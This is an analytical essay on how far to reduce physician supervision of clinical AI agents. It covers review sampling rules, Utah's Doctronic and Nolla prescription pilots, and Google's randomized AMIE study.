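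A service can find errors sooner by choosing which transcripts to read. Software could flag chats in which the patient is old, takes a risky drug or mentions a red-flag symptom. If the flagged chats are a tenth of the total and contain half of the dangerous errors, reading all of them cuts the average time to discovery from ten months to two. Errors in the remaining chats would go unseen, so reviewers should also read some of those at random. Another language model could read every chat at little cost and pass the doubtful cases to a physician. That seems well worth doing, though a model similar to the one being checked may overlook the same errors.

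### Conditions for moving forward and back

A plan for reducing supervision should set the conditions for each step in advance. These should cover results as well as the number of completed chats, because a service can reach any number with poor results. Before reviewing only a sample of chats, a service should know how often its reviewers find a serious problem and how many planted errors they miss. Showing that fewer than 1 chat in 1,000 is dangerous takes about 3,000 chats with no dangerous ones. At 1,000 chats a month, that means three months of full review, which is not a great burden for a service of this size.

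The total may also include too few of the patients most at risk. If only 40 of the 3,000 chats were with people on blood thinners, the service should keep reading every transcript from that group. Supervision does not have to fall at the same rate for everyone. A clinic might review only a sample of chats about sore throats while a physician still signs off on any chat involving chest pain.

The service should return to full review immediately after a single serious injury, at least for similar patients. It should also do so when it adopts a new model, makes a major change to the model's instructions or extends to a new group of patients. It can go back to sampling once it has repeated the checks.

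Detecting a slower decline requires a numerical limit. Suppose reviewers read 100 transcripts a month and normally disagree with the agent in 3% of them. A rule that restores full review after seven or more disagreements in a month would give a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the disagreement rate tripled to 9%, the rule would detect the change in the first month about 81% of the time. The rule works because disagreements are fairly common. If a dangerous error went from 1 in 1,000 chats to 3 in 1,000, the chance of finding at least one example in a month's sample would rise only from 10% to 26%, and one example would not be enough to show that the rate had changed.

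Someone with nothing to gain from cheaper supervision should apply these rules, not physicians whom the agent's developer pays.

### Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals

Utah has gone further than most places in planning to withdraw physician supervision. Under a program that waives some state rules for AI companies, Doctronic runs a system that interviews patients about a drug they already take and decides whether to renew the prescription. The system does not diagnose, so its task is easier than AMIE's. Patients prove their identity and send a photograph of the label, which the system checks against a national record of prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It approves the renewal if the answers are satisfactory and otherwise passes the case to a physician.

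The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. Although titled a draft, it was signed in October 2025. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a newer Utah pilot in which Nolla Health's app issues first prescriptions for acne creams. This pilot follows the same pattern.

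| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne creams) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 patients, reviewed daily |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | A sample each week |

Accounts of the Doctronic plan differ. Fortune (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, which would total over 2,000 if a category means one of the drug classes in the agreement. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians would review a 10% sample of decisions in the second phase, but under the agreement they would review all of them. For 1,000 patients with one renewal each, that would mean either 100 reviews or 1,000, so the state should say publicly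 which plan is in force.

The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no passing threshold for any of them. Under these terms, a system that physicians agreed with 80% of the time would reach the second phase after 250 patients, just like one with 99% agreement. The Utah office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but no particular result requires it to act. Also, 250 patients across about 190 drugs averages little more than one patient per drug.

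Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare. The agreement runs for 12 months from the last signature, on 24 October 2025, and allows one extension of up to another year, which the pilot needed by late 2026.

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. If a second physician had also reviewed the approvals, a few of those would probably have become doubtful. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review.

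At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, of which one physician would question about 65 and both would question about 22. A 5–10% sample in the third phase would include one or two of those 22. Most of the 22 may be harmless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months in, reports no serious safety incidents and rates the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". It also reports that outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system, and that there was not yet robust evidence of benefit.

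The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), from May, proposes tightening the pilot's rules. Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, would be removed from the list, and patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a physician after about 90 days. Members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards and other experts proposed these changes after reviewing the list of drugs, without waiting for a patient to bleed. Reaching the same conclusion by sampling transcripts would have been very slow.

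### The dispute over removing the physician

Supporters' first argument for the pilot is access to care. The May memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and notes that a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that a renewal almost always takes less than 30 minutes. They also argue that patients die because they stop taking their medicines; the figure usually given is 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States.

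Matt Pavelle, one of the founders, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, which includes patients who cannot afford the drug. Thirty per cent of 125,000 deaths is 37,500, and Utah has about 1% of the country's population, so its share would be around 375 a year. Automated renewal could prevent only some of these deaths. Preventing even a small fraction would be a large benefit, but the pilot has not yet measured it.

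The memorandum's better argument compares the system with current practice. Physicians often approve renewals in batches with little review of the individual patient, and pharmacists in most states can already give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. An AI system that asks every patient about side effects may well be more careful than these practices. The memorandum concedes, though, that a pharmacist or an emergency physician has other information, such as from a face-to-face conversation. It adds that missing records matter most in long-term illness, and Doctronic's patients have long-term illnesses.

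In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians similarly objected that a refill request can be an opportunity to notice that a patient is getting worse. This kind of harm is hard to find by reviewing transcripts, because each renewal looks correct by itself. To detect it, the state would have to follow patients' health over time and compare it with that of similar patients who renewed through a doctor.

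The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every refill decision. That was a reasonable answer in April, but it applies only to the first phase. Once the system issues renewals by itself, the state will need evidence about the system's own decisions.

Critics also worry that the system will change after its performance has been measured. Physicians thought Doctronic's system was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it escalated instead of renewing, and Adam Oskowitz, the other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If the system also approved exactly that 31%, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. But no adjustment is that precise, and a looser system would also approve some cases that physicians had wanted to see. The 91% agreement was measured on the stricter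 version, so after a change like this, the pilot should go back to having renewals reviewed before they are issued.

Access and cost support different reductions in supervision. Replacing sign-off with later review gets the drug to the patient sooner. Only cost supports going further and reviewing just a sample, since the patient already has the prescription by the time of review. If a physician earns $150 an hour and takes three minutes over each renewal (both figures invented), reviewing everything costs $7.50 per renewal, while reviewing a 10% sample costs an average of 75 cents per renewal. That difference matters for a cheap service such as Nolla's, which starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). But $7.50 is small beside the $39 that Doctronic charges for a video visit with a physician, and full review provides a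 chance to call back any patient who got the wrong drug.

Nolla has a better case than Doctronic for withdrawing supervision quickly, because its app can choose only from treatments that clinicians approved beforehand and cannot prescribe pills. The wrong cream usually causes sore skin. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations, so up to 20 of the 500 patients in the second stage might get a treatment that a clinician would have changed, and they could use it for a day before anyone noticed. That risk is tolerable for most acne patients, but some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy.

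The law is also unsettled. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically forbid AI prescribing, and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs FDA review. Liability becomes more important as physicians withdraw, because no individual doctor has approved the decision. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed malpractice and capped most claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The May memorandum proposes removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

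Utah has continued to approve pilots despite this. Vaidya (2026) reported in October, in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, that the state had approved three more, including Nolla's, that could eventually provide care without human review. Another of the three, for prescription renewals, had not begun by 8 October.

### Google's randomized study with Included Health

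Before the Boston results were complete, Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced a larger study with Included Health, an American provider of online care. It cited "strong indications of safety" in Boston and gave the number of interruptions by the supervisor as an example of a safety outcome. So a low number of interruptions was already part of the public case for moving to a larger study. In 2026, Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* described the Included Health study as ongoing.

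Randomization could supply the baseline that the Boston study lacked. If one group of patients uses the agent and a similar group gets ordinary virtual care, researchers can compare missed diagnoses, emergency visits and anxiety in the two. The baseline depends on what the comparison group receives. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (October 2026) reports on a study offered to 5,960 adults through the Google Health App. Clinicians rated the medical safety of two specially designed agents about as highly as that of a chatbot with minimal instructions. These ratings help in choosing between chatbots, but every group used one, so the study has no baseline for patients who prepare for a visit without AI.

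Even a nationwide trial may be too small to detect rare harms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious harm from 1% to 2%, researchers need about 2,300 patients in each group. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, they need about 23,500 in each group. They also have to check for harm equally thoroughly in both groups, because physicians who read every AI transcript will find problems that nobody would notice in ordinary care.

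Supervision also complicates the comparison, because a live supervisor and a debrief, as in Boston, would give the AI group an extra doctor. A trial meant to justify reviewing only a sample of cases would have to supervise its own patients that way. An independent board would need the power to restore closer review if the AI group did worse.
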